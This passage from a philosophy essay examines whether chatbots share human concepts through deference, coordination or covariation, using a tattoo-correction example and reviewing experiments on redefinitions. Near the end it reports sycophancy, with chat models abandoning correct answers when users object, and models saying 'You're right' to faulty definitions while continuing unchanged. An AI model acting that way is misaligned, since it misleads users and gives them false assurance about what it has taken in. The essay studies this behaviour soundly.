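Koch argues that language models can meet Kripke's condition even if they have no mental states, which he grants for the sake of argument. He thinks requiring an intention every time someone uses a name would be too demanding, because people mostly use names automatically. Once a woman has learnt the name "Barack Obama", she goes on referring to Obama unless she decides to use the name for something else. On this view, a model that can't form intentions easily meets the condition, because it can't decide to use the name for something else.

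Koch agrees, however, that something must ensure at the moment of learning that the new speaker's use continues the old one, since nobody joins a chain just by starting to make the same noise as other people. In people, this is plausibly an intention to use the name as others do, whoever it refers to. In a language model, he argues, it is the design, since engineers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts. Kripke wanted to exclude speakers who knowingly depart from standard usage. Requiring an intention to conform would exclude them, but so would building a system that can't depart from that usage.

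This reading of Kripke is attractive because it explains why he needed the condition, but general conformity to past usage doesn't determine which chain a particular use of a name belongs to. Training texts use "Napoleon" for the emperor, a pig in *Animal Farm*, a French pastry and no doubt a few pets, and a model learns to continue all of these uses. A user can also add a new chain by writing that her aardvark Napoleon won't eat. Koch allows that a chatbot could inherit reference from a user in this way, but notes that for most current models it would last only as long as the chat. So something must differ between the model's uses of the name to determine which chain each belongs to, even if it isn't an intention.

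Koch's conclusion also concerns only words. Concepts are parts of thoughts, so if a model has no mental states, it has no concepts, and its word "tattoo" could refer to tattoos even though the model lacked the concept TATTOO. Koch's general idea is more useful to Butlin than his conclusion. If all that matters is a mechanism that keeps a speaker's use of words in line with other people's, a readiness to accept correction is enough. It has an advantage over training because it still works after training ends.

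### Reference from the outside

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, concede that AI systems don't satisfy Kripke's condition. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates mortgage applicants as high or low risk. It never points at anything and has no intention to use a term as its programmers do. But Kripke described how reference works in people, and Cappelen and Dever suspect that this is one instance of something more general. They therefore look for features of SmartCredit's history that could play the same role.

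Cappelen and Dever propose that training ties a program's output to the property of being high risk. Programmers label thousands of old cases as high or low risk, score the program on how closely its ratings match the labels, and adjust it accordingly. But suppose that a programmer, Pat, wrongly labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The property shared by all the cases with that label is then *being high risk or being A, B or C*. One option Cappelen and Dever consider is to go by what Pat intended to mark. This avoids the strange result, but it again relies on an intention, this time Pat's.

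For names, they borrow Gareth Evans's idea that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it, even if much of that information is wrong. Evans gives the example of a youth nicknamed "Turnip" who leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip. As they see more of him, most of what they associate with the name comes to derive from the newcomer, and "Turnip" eventually refers to him, though nobody intended to change what the name referred to. The case suggests that intentions control reference less firmly than Kripke's condition implies.

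Likewise, Cappelen and Dever say SmartCredit can refer to an applicant if she is the dominant source of the information it has about her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a language model has just one vector for the name "Muhammad". If the boxer is the dominant source of that vector, then a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. That would be absurd, but in Cappelen and Dever's example the reference attaches to the file of information on the applicant, not to the vector for a name, and a name may play little part in the program's workings. The wording of their principle invites the objection, though, because it mentions information given "in the training stage", whereas an applicant's details are entered when she applies.

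Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that few effects represent their causes. A suntan, for example, doesn't represent the sun. Butlin would agree, which is why he requires that a state have the function of carrying information.

Butlin would have more trouble with how Cappelen and Dever settle disputed cases. They choose the interpretation that gives the system's users the most knowledge, so what the output is about can depend on what people want from it. Suppose a hospital started using a triage chatbot's records of tattoos to trace infections from dirty needles. On their view, the content of those records might shift towards needle marks even though nothing in the chatbot had changed. Butlin holds that content depends on what the makers built the system to do, and that a new use doesn't alter it.

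Cappelen and Deutsch, who deny that sharing reference depends on deference at all, would drop Kripke's condition along with Butlin's disposition.

### Implicit intentions and the threat of a circle

Hattiangadi and Schoubye take the opposite view, arguing that words have no meaning unless someone produces them with the right intentions, and that language models lack such intentions. Their main example is the word "bat". Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean that kind of bat, which would make her remark true. But most people, on reflection, would say that what she said was false. So her intention, rather than the circumstances or her audience's interpretation, seems to determine what "bat" meant.

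They generalise from this that something about the speaker has to connect her use of a word to one convention rather than another, since marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves and the same word can fall under different conventions. A "boot" is footwear in Toronto but may be part of a car in London. They allow that speakers can sometimes leave this connection to others, though they think such cases are rare. If Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and doesn't know which kind of bat they mean, she can still report that someone said so, and the first speaker's intention determines what she has reported.

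These intentions don't have to be explicit. Suppose someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the names, remembers that the F train goes to a station near the university, and tells him to take it. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, she implicitly intends to communicate her belief, which means only that the belief explains what she says. Similarly, her implicit grasp of what words mean consists in having concepts that correspond to them.

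They treat deference in the same way. In their version of the Peano story, the student, Lucy, defers to the webpage where she found the name without needing any beliefs about its author. Her deference is grounded in the fact that she acquired the concept PEANO by reading the page, can combine it with her other concepts, and is disposed to express the resulting thoughts with the word "Peano". If she later gave the name to an aardvark, she would need a second concept, which would explain her use of the name for the animal.

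This seems to make Butlin's argument circular. He says a chatbot has TATTOO because it defers, but if a speaker can defer only because she has the concept, deference can't give it to her.

Lucy's case answers the version of the worry that is about timing. She got the name, the concept PEANO and someone to defer to all at once when she read the page, so a thinker doesn't need to have a concept before deferring about it. The other version is about explanation. Even if the concept and the deference arrive together, they can't each make the other possible.

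We can avoid the circularity by separating having a concept from what makes it a concept of one thing rather than another. A chatbot that defers about "tattoo" must have some state that it can combine with others and that is connected to the word, but that state doesn't have to refer to tattoos independently of the deference. Butlin argues separately that a chatbot could have such states, based on its function and on systematicity, and then uses deference to settle what they refer to. So his account isn't circular, but it depends on those earlier arguments.

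In their case against deference in chatbots, Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat an implicit intention as just an internal representation that explains the right behaviour. If a triage chatbot represents a mark as a tattoo, says "tattoo" for that reason, and would stop doing both when corrected, it has most of what they find in Lucy. They deny that language models have implicit intentions because they think the models have no concepts or any other way of representing things in the world. That is a serious claim, but it isn't an additional problem about deference.

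### One vector for two kinds of bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base the claim partly on how language models encode words. Each token gets a number, and the number determines a vector. They argue that "bat" therefore has the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so nothing inside the model could do what Sita's two concepts do.

This is true only of the first step. A model does look up the same starting vector for "bat" in a nature documentary and a cricket report. But in a transformer, the type of network used for most language models, that vector then passes through many layers, and each layer changes it in a way that depends on the surrounding words. Roughly:

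vector after a layer = vector before the layer + adjustment for context

By the later layers, the vectors for the two uses of "bat" can be quite different. Mandelkern and Linzen make the same point with the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where the kiwi could be a fruit or a bird. They cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early transformer, in which Coenen and colleagues found that the adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses, so one can often tell from the vector which sense is meant.

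BERT can use the words on both sides of "bat", but the models behind chatbots usually adjust a word's vector using only what came before it. If the whole text is "A bat is stuck in the window", only "A" comes before "bat", so the vector for "bat" can't yet favour either sense. A human reader couldn't tell which sense was meant at that point either. A conversation usually provides more context. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot replies that a bat can, the model can use the question when it processes "bat".

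Separate clusters don't show that the model uses the difference, but researchers could test whether it does by intervening, as they did with the Othello network. Suppose a cricket club asks a chatbot about noises in the pavilion roof, and it answers that there may be a bat up there. The researchers could then change the vector for "bat" to resemble the vectors for sports equipment. If the chatbot went on to discuss lost kit instead of wildlife, the original vector would have been helping to explain what it said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give Sita's concept the same explanatory role.

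Mandelkern and Linzen also suggest working out which sense of a word the chatbot is using from the rest of the conversation, without looking inside the model. This reply is less convincing, because Sita's audience relied on the conversation and misunderstood her. Evidence from inside the model is better, because it could show that the chatbot was using "bat" for the animal even when the conversation suggested cricket.

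None of this proves that either vector is about animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still argue, more generally, that vectors are open to endless interpretations. They add that a transformer cannot detect whether its vectors encode language, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. But an externalist shouldn't expect a system to detect this by inspecting itself. Nothing in a nerve cell marks its signals as coming from an eye. If states get their content from their function and history, as Butlin thinks, it is no objection that another network could do the same arithmetic on proteins, or that "bat" starts with a single vector.

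Their remarks about randomness raise a more practical difficulty for Butlin. Chatbots usually choose each token partly by chance, so they can answer the same question inconsistently. When Sita varies her words, she normally still means the same thing. A chatbot might accept a correction about "tattoo" on one run and ignore it on the next. It could still have the disposition to defer, because dispositions can be probabilistic, but a single correction, like the one in Butlin's story, would be weak evidence of it.

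### Water, oxygen and ink

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag gives a different argument against Mandelkern and Linzen. He calls the view that a word's natural history determines what it refers to "naïve externalism". He then asks whether a word's history could explain what it refers to.

His argument relies on a theory of explanation. When we ask why something happened, we usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and a good answer cites a difference between the two. For example, only people with untreated syphilis get paresis. Suppose John has paresis and José and Maryan don't. If he had untreated syphilis and they didn't, that explains why he got paresis and they didn't, even though only about one in ten people with untreated syphilis get it.

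The naïve externalist can say that "water" refers to H₂O rather than to XYZ, the lookalike liquid on Twin Earth, because H₂O is in the history of our word and XYZ isn't. But that history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen, because wherever there was water there was oxygen, so oxygen is in the word's history too.

Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could provide one. It might if chemists used "water" only for pure samples of H₂O, but they also ask for a glass of water, and their standards vary even in the laboratory. A chemist who needs a warm water bath will accept water that would be useless for an experiment sensitive to isotopes. The rest of us would therefore have to defer only to the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that a naïve externalist, who has given up appealing to speakers' beliefs and abilities, can explain how we do this.

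The same problem arises for Butlin's example. Wherever there was a tattoo, there was also ink, skin and a mark on the skin. The history of "tattoo" therefore doesn't explain why the word refers to tattoos rather than to ink marks in general, which is the distinction the chatbot gets wrong. But Butlin, unlike a naïve externalist, can answer that English speakers refuse to call pen marks tattoos and correct people who do. A chatbot that is ready to accept the correction is responding to a difference that a list of what was present would leave out.

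Ostertag's objection also concerns how a word first comes to refer to something, whereas a speaker who defers takes over a reference the word already has for others. A newcomer can use "water" to refer to H₂O without knowing what makes the word refer to H₂O rather than oxygen. So the objection counts more against what Mandelkern and Linzen say about the source of reference than against the idea that a model could borrow it.

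Ostertag points out that Kripke required an intention at every link in the chain through which speakers borrow a word's reference. He accepts that models' words could refer if models had such intentions, or if reference didn't depend on deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

Baggio and Murphy would object at an earlier step, because they hold that it is people who refer, not words. On their view, many people have used "Peano" to refer to Peano, but the word itself has no reference for a model to inherit. If they are right, nobody can show that a chatbot's words refer without first showing that the chatbot itself does. Their view is less of a problem for the tattoo case, where the chatbot needs a standard for using the word. Patients and tattooists can provide one by applying "tattoo" to some marks and not to others, whether or not the word itself refers.

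Other internalists are more open to the idea that chatbots' words have meaning. They hold that a word's meaning depends on its role in a thinker's reasoning. On this view, someone means *and* by "and" if she infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B". In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill used this idea to argue that some of what language models produce is meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND-gate follows the same pattern whether its two states stand for true and false or for bright and dim, so the pattern alone doesn't make anything a statement. Either way, this argument is separate from Butlin's, because it doesn't make a word's meaning depend on other speakers.

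### Meaning without anyone who means it

Some positions fall between the claim that chatbots mean what they say and the claim that their output is meaningless. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is full of meaningful sentences, although the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald argued in 2024 that a language model's output has derived meaning in a similar way. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald think that models don't belong to our speech communities, but that their words refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye associate Pepp with derived meaning too.

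Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy keeps its meaning only because the machine preserves what Carson wrote. A language model produces sentences that nobody has written before. People can read meaning into these sentences, as Sita might read a sentence into a trail left by an ant, but they are then pretending that a competent speaker produced them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning. They add that it can be useful, since we can acquire knowledge by treating a chatbot's reply as if someone had meant it.

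They also test whether models are sensitive to intelligibility by imagining a community whose language looks exactly like English but has very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours and produce the same output. They conclude that the model responds to the statistics of the text, not to its intelligibility.

The test doesn't quite show what they want it to show. The other community can understand its own texts, so its members could presumably understand their model's output, as we understand ours. The two models' words would differ in meaning, but an externalist would expect that of identical systems in different communities, since Putnam said the same about himself and his duplicate on Twin Earth.

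Derived meaning explains new names less well. Koch points out that a model could introduce a name by describing what the name will refer to. Suppose a patient has several rashes and a chatbot suggests calling the oldest one "Rash A". Nothing in the training data referred to that rash by that name, so there was no reference to copy. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. One could say that "Rash A" gets its reference when the patient starts using it, but then the meaning comes from her and not from the training data.

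The idea of derived meaning offers a rival explanation of Butlin's example. If a leaflet called pen marks tattoos, the sentence would be meaningful and false. A reader could complain and the publisher would correct the next edition, but nobody would say that the leaflet had the concept TATTOO. Perhaps the chatbot's mistake is like that, so showing that its words can be false isn't enough to show that it has the concept. The leaflet does differ from Butlin's chatbot, because it has no internal states that the correction could change.

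### The stubborn owner and the meek one

Kripke's aardvark example can help show how much an intention would add to the disposition that Butlin requires. Suppose the owner is stubborn and keeps calling the aardvark Napoleon even after a neighbour tells him that Napoleon was an emperor. He neither intends to use the name as others do nor is disposed to match their use, so he fails both Kripke's condition and Butlin's criterion.

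Now suppose that he hates to annoy anyone and would rename the animal Bonzo at once if the neighbour complained. He is ready to change his use of "Napoleon" to match other people's, but until the complaint, he used the name to refer to the aardvark and not to the emperor. If deference required only a readiness to change one's words, he would be a counterexample.

But Butlin also requires a readiness to change the concept, and the meek owner's concept stays the same. He still thinks his aardvark is hungry after renaming it, and he hasn't discovered that he was wrong about anything. By contrast, if a museum visitor mistook a portrait of Wellington for one of Napoleon and a guide corrected her, she would stop calling the man Napoleon because she no longer thought he was Napoleon.

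Butlin's criterion can therefore separate these cases without mentioning an intention, provided that the system really has concepts and both halves of the criterion hold. We can keep the criterion if we follow Koch in requiring only a mechanism that keeps a speaker's use continuous with other people's, but drop his assumption that models have no mental states. It is also compatible with Mandelkern and Linzen's view, although a history that was enough for a chatbot's words to refer wouldn't give the chatbot the concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's implicit intentions are compatible with it too, since what they dispute is that a chatbot has anything for the disposition to work on. The idea of derived meaning doesn't affect the criterion, but makes it harder to tell from a chatbot's words that the chatbot meets it.

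The criterion fails if Kripke's condition requires an intention in addition to a disposition to defer, as Ostertag's reading of him suggests. It also cannot explain how a chatbot could share our concepts if Cappelen and Deutsch are right that no set of dispositions is enough for shared reference. Cappelen and Dever don't need the criterion, because on their account a system's causal history and its users' interests determine what its words refer to.

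## Two other ways a shared word could pass on a concept

Besides deference, philosophers have proposed two other explanations of how a community's words could give its members concepts with the same reference, and Butlin argues that both would apply to chatbots too. One appeals to the way thinkers keep track of a topic, the other to the way they use one another as sources of information. Neither seems to require speakers to be ready to accept correction.

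### Hesperus, Phosphorus and a common topic

"Hesperus" names Venus as it appears in the evening, and "Phosphorus" names Venus as it appears in the morning. Someone who knows both names can sensibly wonder whether Hesperus is Phosphorus, but not whether Hesperus is Hesperus. Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination*, call the relation between the two uses of "Hesperus" apparent *de jure* sameness. Two elements of a person's thought have it when they seem to her guaranteed to be about the same thing, just because of how they appear to her. She treats them as one topic without investigating, no discovery about the planet could make her surer that they are, and denying it would seem incoherent to her.

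The relation matters for logic. She contradicts herself if she thinks that Hesperus appears in the evening and also that Hesperus doesn't, but if she thinks that Hesperus appears in the evening and Phosphorus doesn't, she has only made a mistake about astronomy.

Schroeter and Schroeter hold that the same relation connects different people. When Burge's patient hears his doctor say "arthritis", he takes her to be talking about what he has been worrying about, without first working out what she means. Such links join past and present speakers into what the Schroeters call a representational tradition. Two thoughts involve the same concept if the right links connect them, much as two people belong to one family because of their ancestry and not because they look alike. The reference belongs to the tradition as a whole and depends on things like what has prompted people to use the word and what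 they use it for. Each member normally inherits that reference.

Their rival is a version of deference in which each speaker has her own rule for finding the reference, such as "elms are whatever the tree experts say they are". If sharing a concept means having the same rule, Putnam and the forester have two different concepts that refer to the same trees. Even two laypeople would have different concepts if they would trust different experts in some imagined situation. Butlin can accept this as far as content goes, because for him content is just reference.

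Schroeter and Schroeter also give two positive reasons for their own view. The first is psychological. If Burge's patient heard a guru announce that doctors are not experts on arthritis, he would immediately understand this as a claim about arthritis. It seems unlikely that he would first check whether he and the guru would trust the same people. The second is that inquiry can overturn almost any belief, including beliefs about whom to trust. If a concept depended on such a belief, someone who discovered that the belief was false could no longer simply contradict what she used to think.

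These reasons help explain people whom deference explains badly. The man with the theory about sofas and the rebel who won't listen to experts both take other people's words to be the same as their own, which is why they can disagree with those people. The view also avoids the circle that arises when a user and a chatbot defer only to each other about "tattoo", because the word's reference comes from its whole history, including the tattoo studios and the needles.

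### What coordination asks of a chatbot

Suppose Butlin's chatbot had replied, "I'd still call that a tattoo." This stubborn reply would have contradicted the user, and the chatbot could contradict her only if it took her "tattoo" to be about the same thing as its own. So on this account, resisting a correction can be as good a sign of a shared concept as accepting it.

The chatbot does need a mechanism that connects each new use of a word with what it has already stored. When a patient mentions shingles, the chatbot must be able to apply its medical knowledge of shingles without first concluding that she means what the textbooks mean. Language models look well suited to this because they give every use of a word the same starting vector, a feature that Hattiangadi and Schoubye counted against them. The patient's "shingles" and the textbook's therefore start out alike, which helps as long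 as the model can still separate different words with the same spelling.

A more serious difficulty is that Schroeter and Schroeter define the relation by how things seem to a conscious thinker. If a chatbot isn't conscious, nothing seems to it to be the case. Butlin instead describes the chatbot as treating its concept and the word as guaranteed to co-refer. There is some basis for this change to their account, since Schroeter and Schroeter attribute the appearance to mechanisms below the level of consciousness, and an immediate disposition to reason about a single topic needn't involve any feeling. But someone who thinks the conscious appearance is essential could reject the change.

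### A family with its own shingles

Butlin allows an exception where a patient's remarks show that she is using "shingles" in a non-standard way. A family that swims off a shingle beach every summer might call the resulting rash "shingles". If the mother told a chatbot that she gets shingles every July, without any sign of the family's usage, the chatbot would take her to mean the viral disease. It might ask about her immune system, because repeated attacks of shingles would be unusual.

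The appearance of a common topic is misleading here. Schroeter and Schroeter say that such an appearance creates only a presumption of shared reference, which other facts can defeat. They mention the name "Madagascar", which once applied to part of the African mainland but shifted its reference because of a persistent mistake. One confused conversation wouldn't have that effect, so the chatbot's concept would still refer to the disease, and the chatbot would have a false belief about the mother.

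Prosser (2019), in *Shared Modes of Presentation*, defends a similar view, but he holds that words with different origins can be different words even if they look and sound the same. On his account, the chatbot's mistake would be about which word the mother used rather than what the word refers to.

A second patient might have learnt "shingles" from other people in the usual way but think that any itchy rash is shingles. She is like the man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Her word has its public meaning, but her belief is false, and the chatbot should tell her so. The two women could send the same first message. To tell them apart, the chatbot would have to ask something like "Did a doctor say it was shingles, or is that what you call it at home?"

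### The man on the television and the man on the train

A chatbot could misunderstand its users even if its concept refers to the right thing. In an example Butlin takes from Loar, two people are watching a man being interviewed on television. They also see him on the train every morning, but they haven't realised he is the same man. One of them says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and the other thinks she means the man on the train. The listener has the right man in mind but has still misunderstood her.

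In the terms used so far, their thoughts match in content but differ in cognitive significance. Butlin relies on Prosser to argue that this won't be a general problem for concepts shared through words. Prosser starts with two inferences in the mind of one person:

- Hesperus is bright. Hesperus is a planet. So there is a bright planet.
- Hesperus is bright. Phosphorus is a planet. So there is a bright planet.

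Only the second inference needs the extra premise that Hesperus is Phosphorus, because in the first the thinker relies on both uses of "Hesperus" having the same reference. Prosser holds that thinking of something under the same mode of presentation consists in being able to rely on sameness of reference in this way. "Mode of presentation" is his term for what Butlin calls cognitive significance.

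He then applies the test to two people. Suppose Jones says "Smith is tall", and Brown has to reason that Jones means the man Brown also calls Smith. Brown needs this extra premise, and if it were false, he could be right about Smith's height only by luck. Now suppose Jones says "Beech trees are tall" to Brown, who can't tell a beech from an elm. Brown can accept this without such a premise. He can't sensibly wonder whether Jones's "beech" refers to beeches, because he has no independent idea of what a beech is. Prosser calls this transparent communication and concludes that the two men think of beeches under the same mode of presentation. Brown's ignorance isn't essential, since two people who both know London well communicate in the same way when they use its name.

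If Prosser is right, a chatbot that recognises "tattoo" as a word it already uses has a concept like the patient's in cognitive significance as well as content. Misunderstandings of Loar's kind can still occur with words like "it". A patient might mention a mole that her husband noticed and a mole that itches, without realising they are the same. If she then writes "It's bleeding", the chatbot may link "it" to the wrong description and still identify the right mole. Butlin expects such words to need interpretation. Prosser is more optimistic, arguing that even "that" can be transparent when two people are jointly tracking a wasp.

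In this sense of sharing, one concept can match two others that don't match each other. The traveller in New York has separate concepts of paracetamol and acetaminophen, while a chatbot may treat the two names as obviously naming one drug. Its single concept would then match each of hers. Strict identity can't work like that, because if A is identical to B and B to C, then A is identical to C. Prosser accepts that his relation lacks this property. He compares it to the relation between earlier and later stages of a person's life, and he returned to the problem in *The Metaphysics of Mental Files* (2020). Butlin gives more weight to the practical point that the chatbot should tell the traveller the two drugs are the same before she takes a full dose of each.

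### Other people as instruments

The second alternative comes from the covariation theories of Jerry Fodor, in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), and Millikan. On these theories, what a concept refers to depends on what the thinker uses it to track. Brook and Stainton's *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997) describes Fodor's version as the view that content is nothing more than causal or lawlike relations between brain states and the world.

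Butlin's example is the curlew, a wading bird. Suppose you can't recognise its call, but your companion can, and he tells you whenever he hears one. Your thoughts about curlews then follow the presence of curlews through him:

curlew → companion says "curlew" → your concept CURLEW becomes active

Fodor compares relying on experts to using scientific instruments. You can detect a curlew through your companion just as you can detect a fever with a thermometer. This would fill the gap that Greenberg pointed out with his jazz case, because other people's reports, at least when they make them, can supply the reliable response that deference alone doesn't.

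A chatbot could do the same with headaches. Suppose it has an internal symbol that becomes active when a patient says she has a headache. Such reports are usually true, so the symbol covaries with headaches and, by this account, refers to them. The match needn't be perfect, since people also misidentify things. The chatbot doesn't have to treat anybody's use of "headache" as a standard, and the symbol needn't be tied to one word, since "J'ai mal à la tête" would also activate it. But the chatbot does need informants who are mostly honest and accurate. If nobody ever told it the truth about their headaches, it might still be disposed to defer, but its symbol wouldn't track headaches.

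### Headaches or only reports of headaches

The obvious objection is that the symbol tracks reports better than headaches. Suppose that in 100 conversations, 40 patients report a headache, 36 of whom have one, and 10 others have a headache but don't mention it. The symbol is active in all 40 conversations that contain a report, but in only 36 of the 46 in which the patient has a headache. If the closest match determined content, the symbol would mean *report of a headache*, and the chatbot would be right even when a patient was lying.

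Fodor's earlier work includes a test for deciding which of a thought's causes it is about. On a dark night a horse may make someone think COW, but only because cows cause that thought. If cows stopped causing it, horses would too, but cows would still cause it if horses stopped, so the thought is about cows. Applied to the chatbot, the test seems to show that its symbol is about reports of headaches rather than headaches. Without reports, headaches would have no effect on the symbol, but the word "headache" would still activate it even if patients started using the word for something else.

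Fodor can give a better answer by using the comparison with instruments. A nurse's belief that a child has a fever matches the thermometer's reading more closely than it matches the child's temperature, but it is still about the child. A defender could add that headache reports come in endless forms, from "migraine again" to "my head is splitting", and that they have nothing in common except the headaches they are about.

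Millikan replies more directly in *Substance Concepts Through Language* (2000), arguing that speech is a medium through which we perceive things and that being told something is not radically different from perceiving it. On this view, we perceive a patient's headache through her words roughly as we see a tattoo by means of light, and needing light to see the tattoo doesn't mean that we see only light. *Why language is not a “direct medium”* (1998) objects that descriptions can't be separated from perception in the ways her view requires. The objection matters for a chatbot, which often has to infer a headache from a patient's description of throbbing behind one eye.

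There is also a functional answer, which fits Butlin's own account of content. Suppose a patient writes, "Sorry, I was only testing you, my head's fine." If the symbol stood for reports, it would still be correct, because she did report a headache. But a triage chatbot should stop recommending painkillers, since its job is to respond to the condition of her head. If it does stop, that is some evidence that it was using the symbol to represent a headache. (Whether someone can think about pain without having felt it is a further question.)

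This answer works better for headaches than Millikan's theory of concepts does. Her 2000 book *On Clear and Confused Ideas* is about concepts of what she calls substances: individuals such as the Empire State Building, stuffs such as milk, and natural kinds such as mice. Headaches don't obviously belong on the list, and tattoos are less likely to. In *Unicepts*, Millikan (2025) also writes that people first discover real kinds through ordinary experience, and that attending to how others use words becomes important later. A chatbot skips the first stage, which would be less of a problem if the community's experience could substitute for its own.

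### If deference fails

Whether the chatbot could still have the concept depends on why deference failed. If it failed because deferring requires an intention, coordination and covariation may both still work, since they rely on mechanisms that link words and states, not on what a speaker intends. But Prosser describes sharing a word as a kind of commitment, and if a commitment requires an intention, he faces the same problem. If Cappelen and Deutsch are right that no set of dispositions is enough for shared reference, coordination remains promising, because it requires actual historical links to other speakers. But if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a language model has no states that represent the world, neither alternative will help, because there is nothing for a word to give content to.

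Where the alternatives do work, they support different verdicts on the tattoo case. Before the correction, the chatbot's symbol became active for pen marks as well as tattoos, so covariation gives some reason to say that the chatbot was tracking ink marks in general and was right about the user's skin. Coordination supports Butlin's verdict that the chatbot was wrong about tattoos, because it took the user's word to be its own. If deference fails, coordination is therefore the better way to defend the claim that the chatbot has TATTOO, but Butlin would have to give up saying that it has the concept because it defers.

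## How present chatbots respond when users correct their words

Anyone can now have the conversation about the pen mark that Butlin had to imagine. A real chatbot will probably apologise and write "pen mark" from then on, but that wouldn't be enough to show that it defers. Butlin's criterion requires the concept to change along with the word, and a chatbot that gives way to every user would also apologise and change the word.

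A user's correction can be kept in three places. It can stay in the current conversation, as part of the text from which the model produces its next reply. Software around the model can save it in a stored memory and supply it again when the same user returns. Or engineers can train the model further on what users have said, so that the correction alters the weights and affects its replies to all users. Any disposition a chatbot has to accept corrections comes from earlier training and is already in the weights when the conversation begins.

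Most experiments test how a model responds within a single conversation. Some give the model a new meaning for a word or symbol and check whether it can use it. Others contradict the model when it is right and check whether it changes its answer. A system that defers should be able to change how it uses a word, but it should not do so for every user who corrects it.

### Giving π a new value

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for tasks at which language models get worse as they get bigger. One of the eleven winners, Redefine, has 1,244 items. In a typical item, π is redefined as 462 and the model has to choose whether its first digit is 4 or 3. Crowdworkers agreed with the intended answer on every item in a sample of at least 50. But in every family of models tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the families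 it did no better than chance. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learnt in training and less on the prompt.

These results are now dated, and most of those models had only learnt to predict text. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance recovered in still larger models on six of the eleven tasks, and that a single worked example in the prompt flattened or reversed the decline on every task that showed it.

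*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. It set π to 4.5, 500 or −10, or swapped it with another constant, and it redefined units, so that a minute might last 100 seconds. Some questions were as simple as multiplying π by 3, while others, such as "What is the Earth's surface area?", didn't mention the constant. Larger models used the memorised values more often than smaller ones did, and were more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. Different ways of prompting changed how often this happened but didn't prevent it.

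The question about the Earth is the closest of these to Butlin's concern, because a model that had changed only its vocabulary would fail it. The question is also slightly unfair. Giving a symbol a new value doesn't change the planet's size, so a sensible person might well reply with the ordinary figure.

Newer models still have some trouble keeping to a user's definitions. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) tested three frontier models on 30 problems in logic and circuit design, in which the prompt redefined an operator or a component. The models persistently went back to the standard meanings. The test was small, but its problems resemble real work, since engineers often redefine a symbol for a single document.

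In tests by Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026, *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*), one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, could take on a new use of an ordinary word when told to. They might tell it to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then ask it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. Across 870 ordered pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter") from 0 to 59 per cent and lowered that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18 to 2 per cent.

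The redefinition did not hold very firmly. Goworek and Dubossarsky then put one more sentence between the instruction and the question. If that sentence used "mouse" in the normal way, as in "The mouse eats crumbs", the model went back to preferring "mouse". A sentence that used "mouse" where one would expect "letter" had the same effect, although such sentences did almost nothing when no redefinition came before them. A person who heard about a mouse eating crumbs might also decide that the redefinition no longer applied. But if a user's correction about "tattoo" were equally fragile, her next remark about the tattoos her toddler had drawn on himself might undo it.

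Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a change in how the model interprets a word from a change in which word it produces. Butlin needs evidence of both changes. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) gives a reason not to infer one from the other. When researchers gave a model definitions of the categories it had to sort texts into, its explanations often became much better but its sorting did not. For LLaMA-3, fixed definitions raised performance by 64.29 per cent on one dataset and cut it by 44.83 per cent on another.

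A model may also accept a definition without taking in its content. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 69 falsified definitions that every model tested failed to catch. Most had a structural fault. For instance, a definition of "conversational" was missing the phrase "between the user and the system". The paper attributes this to models with wide background knowledge filling the gap without flagging it, as a busy human expert might. If so, a chatbot could say "You're right" to a user's faulty definition and go on using the word exactly as before.

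These failures are weaker evidence against deference than they first appear. Nobody who knows mathematics uses π for 462, so a chatbot that deferred to mathematicians would have some reason to ignore the prompt. People follow the odd usage during the exercise and keep their old concept for afterwards. In the tattoo case, however, the user is right about the established meaning and the chatbot is wrong. Redefinition experiments show that meanings learnt in training are hard to override, which could interfere with good corrections as well as silly ones.

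### Giving way to users who are wrong

Chatbots often give way when a user tells them they have made a mistake. This tendency to yield to a user's view, whether or not it is right, is usually called sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, asking "Are you sure?" made chat models abandon a correct answer on 10 to 80 per cent of items, depending on the model and the wording.

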